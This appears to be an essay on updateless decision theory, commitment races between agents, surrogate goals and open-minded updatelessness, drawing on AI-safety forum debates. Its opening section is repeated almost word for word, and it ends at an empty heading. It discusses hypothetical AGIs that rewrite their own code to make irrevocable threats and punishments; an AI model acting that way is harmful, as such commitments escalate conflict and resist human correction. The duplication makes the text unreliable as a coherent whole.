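# Open-minded updatelessness and the debate on how updateless an agent should be

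## Updateless agents and the race to commit first

Updatelessness is a feature of certain theories of rational choice. An agent begins with a prior, the probabilities it assigns before it receives new information. An updateless agent uses its prior to choose the best policy, a full plan for what to do in every situation it might face, and keeps to that policy whatever it later learns. An updateful agent revises its probabilities with each new piece of information and then does whatever looks best. The two leading decision theories, causal and evidential, are updateful in their usual form. The best-known updateless theory is updateless decision theory (UDT), which the computer engineer Wei Dai first described in 2009.

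Updateless agents end up richer than updateful ones in some simple cases, and the debate since about 2020 has mostly been over how far to take the idea. Researchers disagree about whether an agent should hold to its prior about everything, including facts it could work out by thinking, and about what it should do if the prior left out some possibility. AI safety researchers have conducted most of this debate on two forums, LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, and they argue from thought experiments and informal definitions more than from theorems. They care about these questions partly because an AI system that disagrees with its own later choices has a reason to rewrite itself.

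### Counterfactual mugging

The usual argument for updatelessness starts from a thought experiment called counterfactual mugging. A trustworthy person tosses a fair coin. On heads, she asks the agent for $100 and gives nothing in return. On tails, she works out whether the agent would have paid on heads, perhaps by running a copy of it, and if so gives it $1,000. The coin lands heads, and the agent must decide whether to pay.

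An updateful agent refuses to pay because it knows the coin landed heads. The $1,000 was available only on tails, so paying would just lose $100. Before the toss, though, the same agent would have accepted a way to bind itself to pay, because paying on heads is worth ½ × (−$100) + ½ × $1,000 = $450 in expectation, while refusing is worth nothing. With these sums, paying is the better policy even with an imperfect predictor, as long as it is right more than 55 percent of the time.

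This mismatch is called dynamic inconsistency. LessWrong's reference page *Updateless Decision Theory* defines it as cases where an agent, given an early chance to commit, strictly prefers a different choice from the one it would make in the moment. An updateless agent has no such conflict, so it doesn't need to bind itself in advance. It chooses the policy that is best according to its prior, which here is "pay on heads", and pays.

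An evidential decision theorist who has observed *o* takes the action *a* with the highest E[U | *a*, *o*], the expected utility given both the action and the observation. UDT picks the policy π with the highest E[U | π] and does what π prescribes for *o*. Dai's first version of UDT scored single actions, which turned out to be a bug, and the later version scores whole policies. Suppose an experimenter shows the agent a coin toss and offers it a choice of $10 or $20, but pays nothing if its answer differs from the one it would have given had the coin landed the other way. An agent that scores its actions one at a time can settle on $10 if its prior makes it expect that it would have chosen $10 after the other result. An agent that chooses the whole policy at once takes $20 in both cases.

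The same kind of offer can depend on arithmetic instead of a coin. The person making the offer will ask for $100 if the trillionth digit of pi is even, and will pay $1,000 if it is odd and the agent would have paid in the even case. As long as the person did not pick the digit knowing the answer, an agent that has never computed it should treat the two cases as equally likely, and the policy of paying is again worth $450. Unlike the result of a coin toss, the digit can be found by calculation alone, without any observation. An agent that calculates the digit, finds that it is even, and still pays is logically updateless, meaning that it keeps acting on its prior about facts it can work out as well as facts it can observe.

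This commitment is much stranger than the first because it limits how long an agent can think before choosing a policy. An agent that is updateless only about coins can think for as long as it likes. But Abram Demski pointed out in *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection* (2019) that thinking longer is itself a kind of updating, so an agent that is also updateless about logic has to fix its policy early in its reasoning. It has to rely on whatever beliefs it has by then, and those may be bad. Demski noted that the best available account of uncertainty about mathematics gave essentially no guarantees about beliefs formed after only a little thought.

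### Chicken and the advantage of going first

Early commitment becomes dangerous when the other party is also an agent. The AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo named this danger in *The Commitment Races problem* (2019). His argument concerns "consequentialists", which he defines narrowly as agents that choose entirely by expected consequences and do not care how their present options came about, such as whether they result from a threat. Such agents are bullies, because they will threaten anyone who seems likely to give in and unlikely to retaliate. They are also cowards, because they give in to credible threats unless they value their reputation more than what they would lose by resisting.

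Chicken is the simplest game in which this matters. Two drivers head towards each other, each wants the other to swerve, and both do worst if neither does. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) uses a version in which both drivers get 3 if both swerve. If only one swerves, that driver gets 1 and the other gets 5. If both drive on, each gets −9. The first driver to visibly throw the steering wheel out of the window wins, because the other must then choose between swerving for 1 and driving on for −9.

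Which agent commits "first" depends on what each has learned about the other when it chooses, not on clock time. Agents learn about each other on their own timelines, and a consequentialist gives way to the commitments it has learned about by the time it chooses. So a driver who throws out the wheel at noon can still lose to one who does it an hour later, if the noon driver had already predicted and accounted for the later act. A driver who never looks at the other car learns of no commitment, and so has no reason to give way.

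We can calculate the strength of the temptation from the payoffs above. Suppose an agent gives probability *p* to meeting a stubborn driver, who never swerves, and otherwise expects a driver who can predict its policy and will respond as profitably as possible. If its policy is to watch the other car and swerve when necessary, it gets 1 in either case, because the predictor will foresee this and drive on. If its policy is to drive on regardless, it gets 5 against the predictor and −9 against the stubborn driver, or 5 − 14*p* on average. Driving on is the better policy when *p* is below 2/7, about 29 percent. Two agents that both start with *p* at 10 percent will therefore both throw out the wheel, each expecting 3.6, and each will get −9.

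### Why updateless agents are prone to race

A UDT agent behaves as if it had already made every commitment that is best according to its prior, so it does not need to bind itself physically, for example by throwing away a steering wheel. In an example from the LessWrong page, Alice says she will beat Bob up if he steals from her, and Bob steals something small. Under standard game theory, Alice should let it go, since carrying out the threat would now only hurt her. Under UDT, it can be right for her to carry it out, provided that people rarely steal from those who keep such threats, because the policy of keeping them then does her little harm on average.

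Kokotajlo compares going updateless to making a bunch of commitments all at once. An agent has a strong incentive to do this soon, because agents that have already committed can pressure it on any matter where it has not. Yet no real agent can work out all the consequences of what it knows, so each has to decide how long to think about game theory before it commits. He expects the pressure to be worst in acausal bargaining, where the parties never communicate and each reasons about what the other would do. There the other side is in effect reading the agent's thoughts, and bluffing is impossible.

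Two months earlier, Demski had reached much the same point starting from UDT. A UDT agent has the upper hand against updateful opponents, since it can bully them or refuse to be bullied. When two UDT agents meet, each wants to announce its rules first, but also to understand in detail how the other would react to them, and it has to do this without updating on what it finds. In his words, "It's a race to make the most uninformed decision." He compared it to coordinating by having everyone write their decisions on slips of paper with no peeking. The agents also face a harder problem than ordinary players, because they must choose a whole policy rather than a single action, and in less time. He tentatively concluded that being updateless about observations still seemed wise but being updateless about logic did not, though he was uncomfortable treating the two so differently.

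In Kokotajlo's example of how such a race might end, two artificial general intelligences each think briefly about commitment races and then modify themselves to resist, and heavily punish, anyone who bullies them. One counts it as bullying to demand more than the Nash bargaining solution, the agreement that maximizes the product of the parties' gains over what each gets without a deal. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution as its threshold, which gives each party the same fraction of the most it could have gained. When they meet many years later, they are locked into all-out war.

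He gives no figures, but the two standards can recommend very different deals. Suppose B can gain 10 as long as A gains no more than 5, and each further unit for A, up to a maximum of 10, reduces B's gain by two. The Nash solution then gives A 5 and B 10, while the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each of them about 6.7. If A holds to the second standard and B to the first, no deal satisfies both, and each will think the other is demanding too much, even though each is asking only for what its own standard calls fair. Both would have done better to discover the disagreement before committing themselves.

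### Objections

A natural objection is that such capable agents would foresee the bad outcome and choose a better commitment. Kokotajlo replies that they do have a motive to learn more before doing anything drastic, but they also have a motive to commit early in order to influence everyone who may be learning about them, and this makes them commit sooner than is good for them collectively. He compares the situation to the centipede game, in which a pot grows as long as two players keep passing it back and forth, but each would gain by taking it one turn before the other does.

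Another response is that threats and ruinous fights are fairly rare in human society. He replies that an AI could bind itself irrevocably by altering its own code, which humans cannot do, and could more easily prove that it had. Some AIs might also be too powerful to retaliate against, and reputation might restrain them less. He adds that humans do fight and threaten each other under anarchy, and that the aim should be to build something that does so less than humans. A further suggestion is that an AI gullible enough to fall for "commit now, before the others do" would fall for many other silly arguments and so be harmless. He answers only that this would be nice if true.

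The first of these exchanges is the important one, and I doubt that Kokotajlo's reply fully settles it.

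## Updateless agents and the race to commit first

Updatelessness is a feature of certain theories of rational choice. In these theories, an agent chooses a policy, which is a full plan for what to do in every situation it might face. An updateless agent picks the policy that is best by its prior, the probabilities it assigns before taking in new information, and keeps to that policy whatever it later learns. An updateful agent revises its probabilities on each new piece of information and then does whatever looks best. The two leading decision theories, causal and evidential decision theory, are both updateful in their usual form. The best-known updateless theory is updateless decision theory (UDT), which the computer engineer Wei Dai first described in 2009.

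Updateless agents end up richer than updateful ones in some simple cases, and since about 2020 the debate has mostly been about how far to take the idea. One question is whether an agent should hold to its prior about everything, including facts it could work out by thinking. Another is what it should do if the prior left out some possibility. AI safety researchers have held most of this debate on two internet forums, LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, and they argue from thought experiments and informal definitions more than from theorems. They care about the answer partly because an AI system that disagrees with its own later choices has a reason to rewrite itself.

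### Counterfactual mugging

The usual argument for updatelessness starts from a thought experiment called counterfactual mugging. A trustworthy person tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, she asks the agent for $100 and gives nothing in return. If it lands tails, she works out whether the agent would have paid on heads, perhaps by running a copy of it, and gives it $1,000 if so. The question is whether the agent should pay once the coin has landed heads.

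An updateful agent refuses to pay because it knows the coin landed heads, so it can no longer win the $1,000 and paying would only lose it $100. Before the toss, however, the same agent would have accepted an offer to bind itself to pay, because a policy of paying on heads has an expected value of ½ × (−$100) + ½ × $1,000 = $450, compared with $0 for a policy of refusing. This assumes a perfect predictor, but with these sums, paying is the better policy as long as the predictor is right more than 55 percent of the time.

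This mismatch is called dynamic inconsistency. LessWrong's reference page *Updateless Decision Theory* defines an agent as dynamically inconsistent if, in some cases, it would strictly prefer to commit early to a different choice from the one it would make in the moment. An updateless agent doesn't have this conflict, so it doesn't need to bind itself. It follows the policy that is best according to its prior, which here is "pay on heads", so it pays.

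An evidential decision theorist who has observed *o* takes the action *a* with the highest expected utility given both the action and the observation, E[U | *a*, *o*]. UDT finds the policy π with the highest E[U | π] and takes the action π prescribes for *o*. Dai's first version of UDT had a bug because it scored single actions, whereas the later version scores whole policies. For example, suppose an experimenter shows the agent a coin toss and offers it a choice of $10 or $20, but pays nothing if its answer differs from the one it would have given had the coin landed the other way. An agent that scores its actions one at a time can settle on $10 if its prior makes it expect its counterpart to choose $10. An agent that chooses a whole policy takes $20 however the coin lands.

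The same offer can be made with a piece of arithmetic in place of the coin. The person making the offer will ask for $100 if the trillionth digit of pi is even, and will pay $1,000 if it is odd and the agent would have paid in the even case. If she picked the digit without knowing the answer, an agent that has never computed it should treat the two cases as equally likely, and the policy of paying is again worth $450. Unlike the result of a coin flip, the digit can be found by a long enough calculation, without observing anything. An agent that does the calculation, finds that the digit is even, and pays anyway is logically updateless, meaning that it acts on its prior about things it can work out as well as things it can see.

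An agent that is updateless only about coins can think for as long as it likes before choosing a policy. But the decision theorist Abram Demski pointed out in *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection* (2019) that thinking longer is itself a kind of updating. An agent that is also updateless about logic therefore has to choose its policy early in its reasoning, using whatever beliefs it has by then, and those beliefs may be bad. The best account of mathematical uncertainty that Demski knew of gave essentially no guarantees about beliefs formed after only a little thought.

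### Chicken and the advantage of going first

Early commitment becomes dangerous when the other party is an agent too. The AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo named this danger in *The Commitment Races problem* (2019). His argument concerns "consequentialists", which he defines narrowly as agents that choose entirely by expected consequences and do not care how their present options came about, for example through a threat. Such agents are bullies, because they will threaten anyone who seems likely to give in and unlikely to retaliate. They are also cowards, because they give in to credible threats unless their reputation is worth more to them than what they would lose by resisting.

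Chicken is the simplest game in which committing first matters. Two drivers head towards each other, each wants the other to swerve, and both do worst if neither does. In the version from Sauerberg and Oesterheld's *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (2026), both drivers get 3 if both swerve. If only one swerves, that driver gets 1 and the other gets 5. If neither swerves, each gets −9. The first driver to throw the steering wheel out of the window, in plain view, wins, because the other must then choose between 1 and −9.

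Committing "first" here means committing before learning of the other agent's commitment, whatever the clock time. Each agent learns about the others on its own timeline, and a consequentialist gives way to the commitments it has learned about by the time it chooses. So a driver who acts at noon can lose to one who throws out the wheel an hour later, if the noon driver had already predicted that act and taken it into account. A driver who learns nothing about the other has no commitment to give way to.

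Suppose, with the payoffs above, that an agent gives probability *p* to meeting a stubborn driver, who never swerves, and otherwise expects a driver who can predict its policy and respond as profitably as possible. If its policy is to watch the other car and swerve when necessary, it gets 1 in either case, because the predictor will foresee this and drive on too. If its policy is to drive on regardless, it gets 5 against the predictor and −9 against the stubborn driver, or 5 − 14*p* on average. Driving on is the better policy whenever *p* is below 2/7, about 29 percent. If two agents both start with *p* at 10 percent, each will throw out the wheel expecting 3.6, and each will get −9.

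### Why updateless agents are prone to race

An updateless agent does not need a commitment device, because it behaves as if it had already made every commitment that is best according to its prior. In an example from *Updateless Decision Theory*, Alice says she will beat Bob up if he steals from her, and Bob steals something small. Under standard game theory, Alice should let it go, since carrying out the threat now would only hurt her. Under UDT, it can be right for her to carry it out, provided that Bob is unlikely to steal from people who keep such threats, because the policy of keeping them then does her little harm on average.

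Kokotajlo compares going updateless to making many commitments at once. An agent has a strong incentive to do this soon, because agents that have already committed can pressure it on anything it has not yet committed to. Yet no real agent can work out all the consequences of what it knows, so each has to decide how long to think about game theory before it commits. He expects the pressure to be worst in acausal bargaining, where the parties never communicate and each reasons about what the other would do. The other side is then in effect reading the agent's thoughts, and bluffing is impossible.

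Two months earlier Demski had reached much the same point starting from UDT. He observed that a UDT agent can bully updateful opponents without being bullied in return. When two UDT agents meet, however, each wants to announce its rules first and also to understand in detail how the other would react to them, but it has to study the other without updating on what it finds. In his words, "It's a race to make the most uninformed decision." The agents must also choose a whole policy, which is harder than choosing a single action as ordinary players do, and they have less time to do it. He tentatively concluded that being updateless about observations still seemed wise but being updateless about logic did not, though he was uncomfortable with treating the two so differently.

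In Kokotajlo's example of how such a race might end, two artificial general intelligences each think briefly about commitment races and then modify themselves to resist, and heavily punish, anyone who bullies them. One defines bullying as demanding more than the Nash bargaining solution, the agreement that maximizes the product of the parties' gains over what each gets without a deal. The other defines it as demanding more than the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each party the same fraction of the most it could have gained. Many years later they meet and end up in an all-out war that neither can call off.

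He gives no figures, but the two standards can produce very different splits. Suppose B can gain 10 as long as A gains no more than 5, and each further unit for A, up to a maximum of 10, reduces B's gain by two. The Nash solution then gives A 5 and B 10, while the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each of them about 6.7. If A holds to the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution and B to the Nash solution, each will see the other as demanding more than its due, and no deal will satisfy both.

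### Objections

One natural objection is that agents this capable would foresee the bad outcome and choose a better commitment. Kokotajlo replies that they do have a motive to learn more before doing anything drastic, but they also have a motive to influence everyone who may be learning about them, and this makes them commit sooner than is good for them collectively. He compares this to the centipede game, in which a pot grows as long as two players keep passing it back and forth, but each would gain by grabbing it one turn before the other does.

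Another response is that threats and ruinous fights are fairly rare in human society. Kokotajlo answers that an AI, unlike a human, could bind itself irrevocably by altering its own code, and could more easily prove that it had. Some AIs might also be too powerful to retaliate against, and reputation might restrain them less. He adds that humans do threaten and fight under anarchy, and he wants AI systems to do so less than humans. A further response is that an AI gullible enough to fall for "commit now, before the others do" would fall for many other silly arguments and so be harmless. He says only that one should hope so but not count on it.

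The first of these exchanges matters most, and Kokotajlo's reply does not fully settle it. The race depends on each side believing that stubborn opponents are rare. In the Chicken calculation, an agent prefers to watch the road if it thinks more than 2/7 of opponents are stubborn, and understanding commitment races gives it some reason to raise that estimate. But to reach that understanding, it has to think about what others are likely to do, which the race discourages.

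An agent might also refuse to always give in to aggressive demands. Suppose two agents have $10 to divide, and one demands $6, threatening to leave both with nothing if the other refuses. If the other thinks $5 is fair, it can accept with probability slightly below 5/6. The demand then earns slightly less than $5 on average, which is worse than proposing an even split. This policy deters an opponent who knows about it in advance, but not one who committed to the demand earlier, expecting the other agent to give in more readily. It also works smoothly only if both sides have similar ideas of a fair share, which Kokotajlo's two AIs did not.

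Kokotajlo has since suggested that perhaps no simple algorithm like causal, evidential or updateless decision theory does well among many diverse agents that can learn about each other and make binding commitments. Many humans might do better there than any such algorithm. He still hopes this is false, and expects agents worth calling rational to mostly cope.

### Doubts about the hurry, and remedies

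The April 2025 post *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (ASI is artificial superintelligence) argues that agents don't need to hurry. An agent only has to commit before it examines the other side's commitment, and it can put that off for as long as it likes. Agents dividing a pie could therefore take their time, claim about half each, and attach a graded punishment to any overlap. In the post's example, each side claims 51 percent, destroys whatever the other holds above 49, and destroys a further half point for every point by which its own share falls short of 51. Both end up with 47 percent, a modest loss.

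Four days later the author reported a potentially fatal flaw. An agent would gain by adding an exception to its commitment, under which it yields to any opponent that committed before it could have known about the exception. The exception cannot encourage such opponents, since by definition they did not know about it. But then committing early and blindly to a stubborn position wins after all, so the race to commit first may resume. The flaw does not undermine the more modest claim that graded punishments would keep a small overlap from turning into a disaster.

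Agents could instead try to slow the race down by registering commitments with a shared institution. Each commitment would bind only after a fixed delay, during which its maker could withdraw it. Two drivers who throw out their steering wheels a second apart would then have time to notice. If only the later party may make its final decision depend on the other's, the second driver also has a safe option, which is to drive on unless the first does. The scheme needs everyone to use the same register, and an agent in a hurry has a reason to commit elsewhere. It would not have helped Kokotajlo's two AIs, which bound themselves years before they met.

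Without such an institution, conditional commitments are weaker than they look. DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (Center on Long-Term Risk, April 2026) considers two AIs that can each lock a successor into demanding 60 percent of some resource. Each could add a clause that drops its demand if it is incompatible with the other's. But each may leave the clause out because it expects the other to exploit it by demanding more.

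The agenda's preferred remedy is a safe Pareto improvement, a change to the way agents bargain that leaves all of them better off whatever their original strategies were. It accepts that agents may make incompatible demands and tries to reduce the harm that results. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed an early form of the idea in 2016. An agent gives its successor a surrogate goal, something new that the successor cares about slightly more than the original goal, so that threateners will target that instead. The successor concedes as readily as before, but a threat that is carried out damages something the original agent never valued.

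Sauerberg and Oesterheld give a worked example based on Chicken, in which the second player has an extra option, Concede, that yields 8 to the first player and 0 to the second. No sensible player would choose it, because swerving is always better. The players agree to play a symbolic round first, in words only, and bind themselves to act on its result. If the first says "dare" and the second says "swerve", they actually play Dare and Concede, and the first gives the second 3 of the 8. If both say "dare", they draw lots to decide whether they really crash or both swerve. The payoffs change as follows, with the first player's listed first.

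| Outcome | Original game | With the agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| First dares, second swerves | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| First swerves, second dares | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

Each payoff *v* has become 0.5*v* + 2.5, so the strategic position is the same as before. For instance, the threshold for driving on regardless is still 2/7. Neither player has to say who would have won or agree on what is fair. However, the argument assumes that people play two games with the same structure in the same way. The race to commit also continues, though with less at stake.

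DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2025), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, gave conditions under which each agent would choose to take part. But they assumed that agents commit independently of one another, which excludes attempts to influence others by committing first. DiGiovanni thinks the core of the argument holds without that assumption, though this needs checking. An agent might also raise its demands because conflict has become less harmful, and others who foresee this might decline to take part.

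Surrogate goals arguably work only if an agent adopts them before it makes any other bargaining commitment, and DiGiovanni counts resolving to follow UDT as a commitment in itself. An agent that goes updateless before it has thought of surrogate goals may therefore have ruled them out, unless its commitment allows for ideas it had not yet conceived of, as open-minded updatelessness proposes.

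## Open-minded updatelessness and possibilities the agent had not conceived of

An agent that commits early has had little time to think, so its prior may leave out something important. For example, the agent may never have considered that the other side could hold an unfamiliar idea of fairness and refuse any deal that falls short of it. If the agent thinks of this later, it may wish it had committed to a different plan. In *Open-minded updatelessness* (July 2023), Macé, Clifton and Kollin of the Center on Long-Term Risk argue that an updateless agent should then choose its plan again, using the prior it should have had at the start. They fear that commitment races will push early AI systems into a hasty form of updatelessness that handles such discoveries badly.

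### Unawareness and uncertainty

An agent that is uncertain about a possibility has thought of it and gives it some probability, which evidence can raise or lower, while an agent that is unaware of the possibility has not thought of it. Someone playing a board game may be uncertain which cards her opponent holds, but she may also be unaware of a crucial rule and discover it halfway through. Discovering the rule is an example of awareness growth, which means coming to conceive of a possibility that was missing from the prior.

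Ordinary Bayesian updating cannot handle awareness growth. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a hypothesis *H* after evidence *E* is P(*H*) × P(*E* | *H*) / P(*E*), so a hypothesis that starts at zero stays at zero. *On the truth-convergence of open-minded Bayesianism* (Sterkenburg and de Heide, 2021) explains that a standard Bayesian has to give probability zero forever to any hypothesis missing from the original list. Wenmackers and Romeijn proposed a way around this in 2016, which they called open-minded Bayesianism, and Macé and his co-authors took the term from them.

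When an open-minded agent becomes aware of new possibilities, it forms a new prior over the larger set. It sets this prior from the standpoint of "time 0", when it went updateless, and so leaves out the evidence it has gathered since. For example, if an opponent's odd behavior makes the agent think of a new type of opponent, the agent estimates how likely that type was before the game began. A Bayesian who had known of the type all along would instead update on that behavior.

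### Closed-minded and open-minded agents

A closed-minded updateless agent ignores awareness growth and keeps to its old plan. This makes it dynamically consistent, but it does badly if its prior left out something important. Sometimes the old plan also gives no guidance, for instance if the agent discovers a rule that forbids its planned move. Macé and colleagues do not think this lack of guidance matters much, because the agent could then become open-minded or follow the closest plan that is still possible.

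They say that an agent has open-minded priors if, whenever its awareness grows, it adopts the prior it should have had at time 0 over everything it is now aware of, judging by what it now thinks. They then define two kinds of open-minded agent:

- **Ex ante optimal open-minded updatelessness (EA-OMU).** The agent has open-minded priors. Each time its awareness grows, it switches to the policy that looks best from time 0 under the new prior. It can only choose among policies that fit what it has already done, so a driver who has thrown out the steering wheel cannot switch to a policy of keeping it.
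- **Unexploitable open-minded updatelessness (UE-OMU).** The agent does the same unless revising its policy would let an adversary exploit it. In that case it keeps to a policy that it found acceptable before its awareness grew.

One reader compared the general approach to a paper by the philosopher Chris Meacham, *Binding and Its Consequences*. As the reader recalled it, Meacham's agent estimates its initial probabilities and then follows the plan that was best according to them. On both accounts, the later self works out what it would have been right to commit to and does that, without the agent ever having bound itself.

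### Alice and the crazy predictor

"Open-Minded Updatelessness" illustrates this with a game of Chicken between Alice and a predictor. The predictor moves first, choosing its best response to Alice's whole policy, which it foresees perfectly. Alice sees its move and then makes her own. She gets 0 if she dares (drives on) and the predictor swerves, −1 if she swerves and the predictor dares, and −10 if both dare.

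As in the earlier game of Chicken, the predictor dares if Alice's policy is to swerve after a dare, and swerves if her policy is to dare whatever happens. An updateless Alice who knows only of this "normal" predictor therefore commits to daring and gets 0, her best possible result. An updateful Alice would swerve after a dare, so the predictor would always dare and she would get −1.

Suppose the predictor might instead be a "crazy" type that dares whatever Alice's policy is, like the stubborn driver in the earlier game. A crazy predictor may be rational but have unusual preferences, or it may dare by mistake. Let *p* be the prior probability of the crazy type. If Alice always dares, she gets 0 against the normal type and −10 against the crazy type, for an average of −10*p*. If she swerves after a dare, she gets −1 against either type. She should therefore swerve after a dare if *p* is above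 1/10.

| Alice's policy after a dare | Normal predictor | Crazy predictor | Average if *p* = 1/2 | Average if *p* = 1/20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dare | 0 | −10 | −5 | −0.5 |
| Swerve | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |

So far this is ordinary uncertainty, which an updateless agent can handle by choosing the better row in advance. A new problem arises if Alice starts out unaware of the crazy type. She is then certain that her policy of daring will make the predictor swerve, but she sees it dare. She had assigned this event probability zero, so updating on it with Bayes' rule would mean dividing by zero. Macé and colleagues assume that the surprise makes her think of the crazy type, though they note that she might also suspect her senses are deceiving her.

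A closed-minded Alice dares anyway. An EA-OMU Alice first asks what probability she should have given the crazy type at the start. If she thinks she should have given each type a probability of 1/2, daring had an expected payoff of −5 and swerving −1, so she swerves.

If she settles on 1/20 instead, she dares, even though she is about to crash. A normal predictor would have foreseen her dare and swerved, so this one must be crazy. The predictor's dare changes which hypotheses she considers, but she does not count it as evidence for any of them. An EA-OMU agent is therefore still updateless and can still do things that look terrible in the moment.

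### Exploiting an open mind

Suppose Alice would give the crazy type a probability above 1/10 once she thought of it. A normal predictor can foresee that if it swerves, the crazy type will never occur to her and she will dare, but if it dares, she will think of the crazy type and swerve. So the predictor dares in order to make her aware of the crazy type, and she gets −1 when she would otherwise have got 0.

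Macé and colleagues call such an agent awareness growth-exploitable. This means that some type of adversary does best by a policy that increases the agent's awareness, and that against this type, the policy the agent thinks best after the increase does strictly worse than its old policy would have, when both are judged from the new awareness state.

A UE-OMU Alice is safe from this. She sees that revising her policy would make her exploitable, so she keeps daring, and a normal predictor that foresees this will swerve. Compared with an EA-OMU Alice, she gains 1 if the predictor is normal and loses 9 if it is crazy. By the prior she now accepts, she expects −5 at *p* = 1/2, when she could have expected −1. In this game she does what a closed-minded agent would do. UE-OMU and closed-minded agents behave differently only where no adversary stands to gain from making the agent aware.

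No policy can be both ex ante optimal and unexploitable in this game when *p* is above 1/10. After a dare, Alice must respond to both types of predictor with the same action, but ex ante optimality requires her to swerve and unexploitability requires her to dare. The same conflict can arise whenever an adversary can reveal information that changes the agent's plan, and the new plan is better on average, judged from the start, but worse in the cases where the adversary reveals the information.

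The authors prefer EA-OMU and think that UE-OMU gives too much weight to avoiding exploitation. If Alice had known about crazy predictors from the start and thought them likely enough, she would have chosen to swerve after a dare, and a normal predictor would have exploited that too. So being open-minded leaves her no worse off than full awareness would have. She also cannot dismiss crazy predictors as a mere theoretical possibility, because she may actually face one.

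### Objections from readers

In the comments on *Open-minded updatelessness*, Dagon objected that any way of revoking a commitment loses value in the usual game of Chicken. If Alice is confident she is moving first against a rational opponent, she should commit to daring, and being able to back out can only hurt her. If she suspects her model of the opponent is wrong, she should allow for that in her prior.

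One author replied that Alice gives up no expected value according to the prior she now thinks she should have had. The author agreed that she should include a "catch-all" hypothesis that everything she has thought of is wrong, and that this might make her more cautious about committing. But she still has to decide what to do once a specific new hypothesis occurs to her. A catch-all is also hard to use, since Alice would have to assign a probability to each of her opponent's moves given that all her specific hypotheses are false. Sterkenburg and de Heide raise a similar difficulty about Wenmackers and Romeijn's version, which leaves these probabilities as undefined symbols.

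Kokotajlo, who had described commitment races four years earlier, doubted that the proposal does much about them. If agents revise their priors when they meet a strategy they had not thought of, others have a reason to commit to "crazy" strategies to cause that revision. Someone who knows that an agent is EA-OMU could threaten it, expecting its awareness to grow and the agent to then give in. He asked why this is any less objectionable than ordinary exploitability, where an agent receives threats because it gives in to them.

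An author replied that other agents gain an incentive only to tell the agent things it would have wanted to know at the start, and asked whether Kokotajlo thought Alice should never swerve, however likely crazy predictors were. This is a good answer to the charge that open-mindedness makes Alice irrational, but a weaker one to the charge that the race goes on, because a fully aware updateless agent would also give way to some early commitments, and an open-minded agent copies it.

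Kokotajlo did see a possible benefit, which is that an opponent may find it harder to change the prior an agent reconstructs than to change its current beliefs. If the agent has already conceived of a strategy, seeing someone use it does not change the reconstructed prior. He found it plausible that this reduces the problem, but wanted to see how much. The author described the benefit differently, saying that agents may make commitments based on poor priors because they think learning more first is dangerous. An EA-OMU agent can keep discovering possibilities after going updateless without having to stick to a plan that ignores them.

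### Where the revised prior comes from

Alice's decision depends on whether *p* is above or below 1/10, so she needs a way to set *p*. Macé and colleagues treat *p* as an input to their model. Their definition uses the prior an agent "should have" assigned, but they leave open what makes a prior the right one. They are attracted to the idea that the agent has general principles for assigning a prior to any awareness state and reapplies them each time its awareness grows.

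The simplest candidate is the principle of indifference, which gives every hypothesis the same probability. This is how Alice arrives at 1/2. The example is meant only as an unrealistic illustration, and the result depends on how she divides up the possibilities. If she distinguishes ten kinds of normal predictor and one kind of crazy predictor, the same principle gives the crazy kind a probability of 1/11, and she should dare. She could instead think about how opponents come to be the way they are. For example, evolution might have given some a preference for crashing. But she would then need a prior over such processes, and could face the same difficulty there.

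Under reverse Bayesianism, a popular proposal in philosophy, an agent keeps the ratios between the probabilities of the mutually exclusive possibilities it already knew about when it thinks of a new one. Suppose an agent gives 60 percent to one hypothesis and 40 percent to another, then thinks of a third and gives it 50 percent. The first two must fall to 30 and 20 percent, which keeps their ratio at three to two. The rule does not directly restrict the probability of the new hypothesis. Alice began with only one type of predictor in mind, so she has no ratio to preserve, and the rule allows any value of *p*.

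The rule may also be wrong. Mahtani (2021) and Steele and Stefánsson (2021) argue that it cannot hold in general, because becoming aware of a new possibility can change how likely the old ones are relative to each other. Suppose a detective thinks the butler and the cook are equally likely to have committed a murder in a locked study. She then realizes that there could be a hidden passage from the kitchen. Although she has not found one, the possibility makes the cook a more likely suspect than the butler. Reverse Bayesianism would require her to keep treating them as equally likely.

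Another difficulty is that people often think of a hypothesis because it fits what they have just seen. Sterkenburg and de Heide proved that none of Wenmackers and Romeijn's versions of open-minded Bayesianism, including one that preserves the old ratios, guarantees that an agent's predictions will converge on the truth, even after the agent adds the true hypothesis to its list. The agent can keep adding false hypotheses that are each tailored to the data so far, and these can keep misleading it. Sterkenburg and de Heide's own version restores the guarantee by limiting the priors of new hypotheses and giving them no credit for fitting old data.

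The result concerns learning from data, not bargaining, but Alice is in a similar position. She thinks of crazy predictors because she has just seen a dare. Judging them from time 0 is supposed to stop her from counting the dare in their favor. She may not be able to do this in practice, because she has to imagine what she would have thought of an idea she did not have then, when she has already seen the dare that suggested it.

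The right value of *p* may also depend on what agents like Alice do. Dagon remarked that a "crazy" opponent could just as well be a normal one who managed to commit first. If so, the more agents give way to such opponents, the stronger the incentive to become one, and the more of them there will be. Alice then cannot treat *p* as fixed when choosing her policy.

Macé and colleagues also mention giving more weight to simple or natural hypotheses. They admit that a complete procedure for setting priors would often take too much computation, but think it might be a useful starting point. Another commenter doubted that any of these approaches is useful yet, or that there is an ideal prior to approximate. The proposal therefore does not by itself determine what an agent should do, since two EA-OMU agents with identical experiences and payoffs could do opposite things if they set their priors differently.

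Jesse Clifton has since explained that the original idea allowed an agent to revise its prior either by becoming aware of new possibilities or by "philosophy", which means reflecting on the principles for setting priors. Such reflection could let an agent that had committed using an arbitrary prior correct that prior without discovering a new hypothesis. This makes the proposal more useful for an AI system that becomes updateless while it is still naive. But it also makes legitimate revisions harder to identify, because an agent that dislikes the results of its prior can always reconsider its principles.

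### When an open-minded agent would close its mind

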